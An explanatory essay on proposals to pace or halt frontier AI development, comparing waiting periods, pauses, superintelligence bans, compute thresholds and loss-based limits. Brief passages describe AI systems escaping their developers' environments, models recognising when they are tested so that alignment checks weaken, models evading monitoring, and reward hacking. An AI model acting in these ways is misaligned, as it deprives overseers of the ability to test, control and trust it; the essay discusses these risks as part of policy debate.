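Amodei wrote in September that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". This is true of AI as a whole, since models would keep improving under his proposals, and he expects progress to still feel fast.

But people can also halt a specific part of a technology for a limited time, and several of Amodei's measures do this. Anthropic stopped pretraining one model from November to January. A company that observes a waiting period stops using its best model for one purpose. Amodei also supports restrictions with no fixed end. He wants the government to be able to block the training of models that present an unacceptable risk, and he thinks no company should let AI systems build their own successors without human involvement.

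The same measures also steer AI development. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 other employees. If this brings safeguards earlier and new abilities later, it changes the order of development. Pacing therefore steers development through small halts, and Amodei's reassurance is accurate only about their combined effect.

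Amodei also defends having waited until 2026. In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Amodei thinks a pause then made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, so using them to study the alignment of dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what can go wrong.

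He is right about experiments on models. If a pause in 2023 had simply moved every later model back by six months, researchers would have had no more time to study the models of 2026 than they have had anyway. But a pause gives more time to work that does not depend on what is paused. Before the dangerous models arrived, legislators would have had six more months to write laws, diplomats to hold talks, and engineers to develop ways to check how other countries use their chips. The letter's signatories wanted laboratories to spend the pause agreeing on safety rules that outside experts would check. Amodei himself now lists time for public deliberation among the benefits of pacing.

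The comparison with bacteria also fits badly with his April 2025 essay. In it he described how Anthropic's researchers found more than 30 million concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model released in March 2024, and he treated this as real progress towards understanding more powerful systems.

### How much time pacing would gain

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the development of AI, has estimated how far these measures would delay two milestones. One is the full automation of AI research, by systems as good as the best human researchers. The other is the automation of nearly all white-collar work. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median results:

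| Waiting period before a new model may do AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 days, as Amodei proposes for a law | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| 14 days, as Anthropic has adopted | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The figures for the longer period assume that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. Anthropic's commitment covers only models that advance the frontier. The figures for the 14-day period assume that it stays in force throughout the acceleration, although Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment. All four figures are midpoints of wide ranges, so the true delays could be much shorter or longer.

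Suppose each new model takes eight units of research. Researchers complete one unit a month with the present model, and each new model doubles their speed. During a waiting period, they keep using the previous model instead of the new one.

| Months needed for | No wait | Wait of half a month | Wait of 2.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| First new model | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Second | 4 | 4.25 | 5.25 |
| Third | 2 | 2.25 | 3.25 |
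| Fourth | 1 | 1.25 | 2 |
| Total | 15 | 15.75 | 18.5 |

A wait usually delays progress by half its length, because the researchers keep working at half speed during it. The longer wait adds less than a third to the time needed for the second model, but it doubles the time for the fourth, which the researchers finish before they are allowed to use the third. A fixed waiting period therefore limits the speed of development, with little effect while progress is slow and more as AI speeds up its own development.

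The six-week delay to pretraining does much less. Lifland's median estimate is that it delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. The estimate assumes that other research continues, as it has at Anthropic. When the training run starts in January, it can use whatever methods researchers have found by then, so the delayed model may be better than the one they would have trained in November. Amodei expects smaller-scale research to recover some of the lost time, but much less than all of it. The two men may be measuring different things, because a model can arrive several weeks late while the field loses only a few days.

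These delays are short compared with Amodei's own aims. In September he wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would provide about 15% to 40% of that extra time, even measured by the later milestone. The rest would have to come from a longer waiting period, which he would let a government agency impose, or from other limits.

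The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) thinks the whole approach is wrong. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first described Amodei's plan as slowing to 50, but changed the figure to 85 after reading that the wait would be up to 14 days for each generation of models. He says the driver has to stop. If reaching a critical level takes six more generations, the waits would total at most 84 days.

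Slowing down in fog helps more if the driver can see the edge in time to brake. Amodei thinks researchers learn a lot from each model and would notice the danger in time. Häggström's comparison fits better if a model could pass the critical level before anyone noticed.

### Pausing in order to negotiate

Lifland and his colleagues reject Amodei's view that the risks can become very small within a year or two. They expect that it will take many years to learn how to make superintelligence safe. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, they conclude that the United States cannot slow down for long enough alone. They argue that it should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain some time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown for both countries. If China proved determined to race regardless, American companies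 would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

Under this plan's assumptions, neither superintelligence nor the race is inevitable, but a one-sided halt cannot last. The pause uses up some of the lead that the fallback relies on. Suppose the United States is nine months ahead. If the talks fail after a complete three-month pause, it has six months left for caution, but after an eight-month pause it has only one. So the first pause has to be short, or China has to respond quickly.

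Amodei's worry about authoritarian rivals is a reason not to stop alone, but it doesn't rule out a halt that includes China. Mowshowitz would like him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. Amodei's other reasons, that AI has great benefits and that people can build it safely, suggest he might still refuse. If so, his disagreement with Lifland is mainly about how dangerous AI is, and China matters less to it than the argument implies.

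It is uncertain what China would do. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. A month later his government set a target of more than 90% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2030. China can therefore support international rules while spreading the technology as fast as it can, and neither policy commits it to slowing frontier development. When Trump hosted a Chinese state visit in September 2026, the White House took steps to set up a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents. A hotline would not limit AI development, but it is a form of cooperation, and the two governments would need far more cooperation to agree on a pause.

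### Prohibiting superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Its signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. The statement opens with praise for AI tools that could improve health and prosperity, so the signatories were trying to oppose one outcome without opposing AI in general.

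The year before, Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, had published a more detailed plan, *A Narrow Path*, with three co-authors. It proposed measures to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, including bans on AI systems that improve other AI systems at machine speed and on systems that can escape the environment their developers put them in. Like the statement's signatories, Miotti and his co-authors thought people should be able to keep and develop other kinds of AI.

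In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty for the same purpose. Lifland names it as one of the deals his group would accept. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stopped anyone from training a model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Countries would register every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a common type of AI chip, and would forbid research that brings superintelligence closer.

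Outside experts estimate that OpenAI used about twenty times as much computation to train GPT-4 in 2022 as the treaty would allow. Although the treaty is aimed at superintelligence, it would therefore stop companies from training almost any new general-purpose frontier model, while people could keep using existing ones. Programs that predict protein shapes need much less computation and could continue to improve. Superintelligence can in principle be separated from ordinary AI, but drafters who don't know where superintelligence begins have to leave a wide safety margin, which would also halt much of the progress that the October statement's signatories welcomed.

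Governments have banned things that didn't yet exist, which critics say nobody can do. In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, they agreed not to station nuclear weapons in orbit, where nobody had put any. In 1995 they banned lasers designed to blind soldiers before any army had used them widely. The drafters of those bans could describe exactly what they were forbidding, but "AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task" describes a result. A company training a model may not know whether it will achieve that result until the training is over, when it is too late for a ban to prevent it.

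The objection therefore applies to a law that names only superintelligence, but not to rules about the steps towards it, such as large training runs or letting AI direct AI research, because those steps exist and inspectors can look for them. Such rules will also restrict some harmless work, and people who want a ban have to decide how much of that they will accept.

According to UA.News, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, have suggested flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. These limits could address fears of a rapid escalation beyond human understanding, but they would apply only once superintelligence exists, which is too late for anyone who thinks the first one could be fatal.

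### Limits on computing power

Any limit on computing power has to account for improving methods. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published new evidence on this in December 2026, writing in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had contributed most of the recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier.

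A limit of 10²⁶ FLOPs would have missed most of the year's Claude models, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish wants to lower the threshold at which regulation begins to 10²⁵, the report says, and he acknowledges that this would probably affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold each year. At that rate, efficiency gains would cancel out McCandlish's tenfold reduction in about 15 months.

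The draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations would last longer but not indefinitely. If methods improved sixfold a year, a developer could match today's 10²⁶-operation models within that limit in a little over two and a half years. The treaty would therefore also restrict research, because a computing limit alone only delays an ability. A lasting halt requires stopping the discoveries that reduce the computation needed.

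Lower limits are also harder to police. In training, an H100 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Reaching 10²⁶ operations in 100 days would take about 29,000 of these chips, which are hard to hide. Reaching 10²⁴ in the same time would take only about 290, which would fit in a small data centre. Sixteen chips would take about five years to reach 10²⁴, so the treaty's low threshold for registration is less excessive than it first appears.

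Kaplan's disclosure prompted a dispute about Plan A, the AI Futures Project's preferred agreement between the two countries. Under Plan A, developers would publish their improved methods, and inspectors would monitor every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, worried that unmonitored clusters might already be large enough, or might soon be. Another forum user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's statement covered only most of its models and that the strongest may have used more computation. He estimated that even with the latest methods, a developer would still need about 10²⁶ operations to match Anthropic's Fable 5.0. Both could be right, because whether a cluster is large enough depends on how capable a model must be before it is dangerous.

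Lifland favours capping the total computing power a company uses for AI research, rather than the amount used in any one training run. Researchers find better methods largely by running experiments, and Kaplan still regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so such a cap would slow the improvements that make limits on training runs obsolete. The cap would become less effective if AI systems learned to choose experiments so well that they needed far fewer.

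### Limits on what models can do

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes comparing models by how well they predict text they have not seen, instead of by the computing power behind them. At each step, the model assigns a probability p to the *token* (a word or part of a word) that actually comes next. The *loss* is the average of −log p, so better predictions give a lower loss. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.8 means that the model is about as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens.

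On OpenAI's test, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Below 0.8, OpenAI's models developed abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity that the company calls transformative. Pachocki wants companies to agree not to cross certain limits, based on loss and other measurements, until they have better ways to understand and monitor their models. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he expects further abilities to appear at losses of about 0.68 to 0.7, though OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

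He proposes a conditional halt, in which companies would stop at an agreed point and continue once they had met an agreed standard. The proposal also avoids a weakness of computing limits, because better methods lower the loss and so bring a company closer to the stopping point.

Kaplan replied that loss is a poor guide to ability, because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for completing tasks. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for several OpenAI models, with their scores on a general index of ability that Anthropic uses:

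| Model | Loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also warned that such a limit could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat for high scores. Pachocki had also asked for limits based on other measurements, so these are objections to relying on loss alone.

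Limits based directly on a model's abilities address what people fear, but they depend on testing models that already exist, and models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested. Pachocki expects current methods of checking models' alignment to become less effective for this reason. Kaplan notes that it also complicates Anthropic's finding that its larger recent models score better on automated tests of misbehaviour.

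Kaplan would combine several measures: tests of models' abilities after training, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, evaluators inside companies, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, and a waiting period before companies use a new model to build its successor. Each covers something another misses. A waiting period, for instance, applies even to a model whose dangerous abilities nobody has discovered yet.

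Tracking the speed of research depends on information that companies prefer to keep secret. Model Evaluation and Threat Research, a nonprofit, found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier and concluded that the company's public risk report understated the acceleration, according to Boston 25 News's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Anthropic's redactions prevented the nonprofit from publishing more detailed estimates. McCandlish defended the redactions partly on safety grounds, arguing that revealing the causes of the speed-up might show other companies how to go faster.
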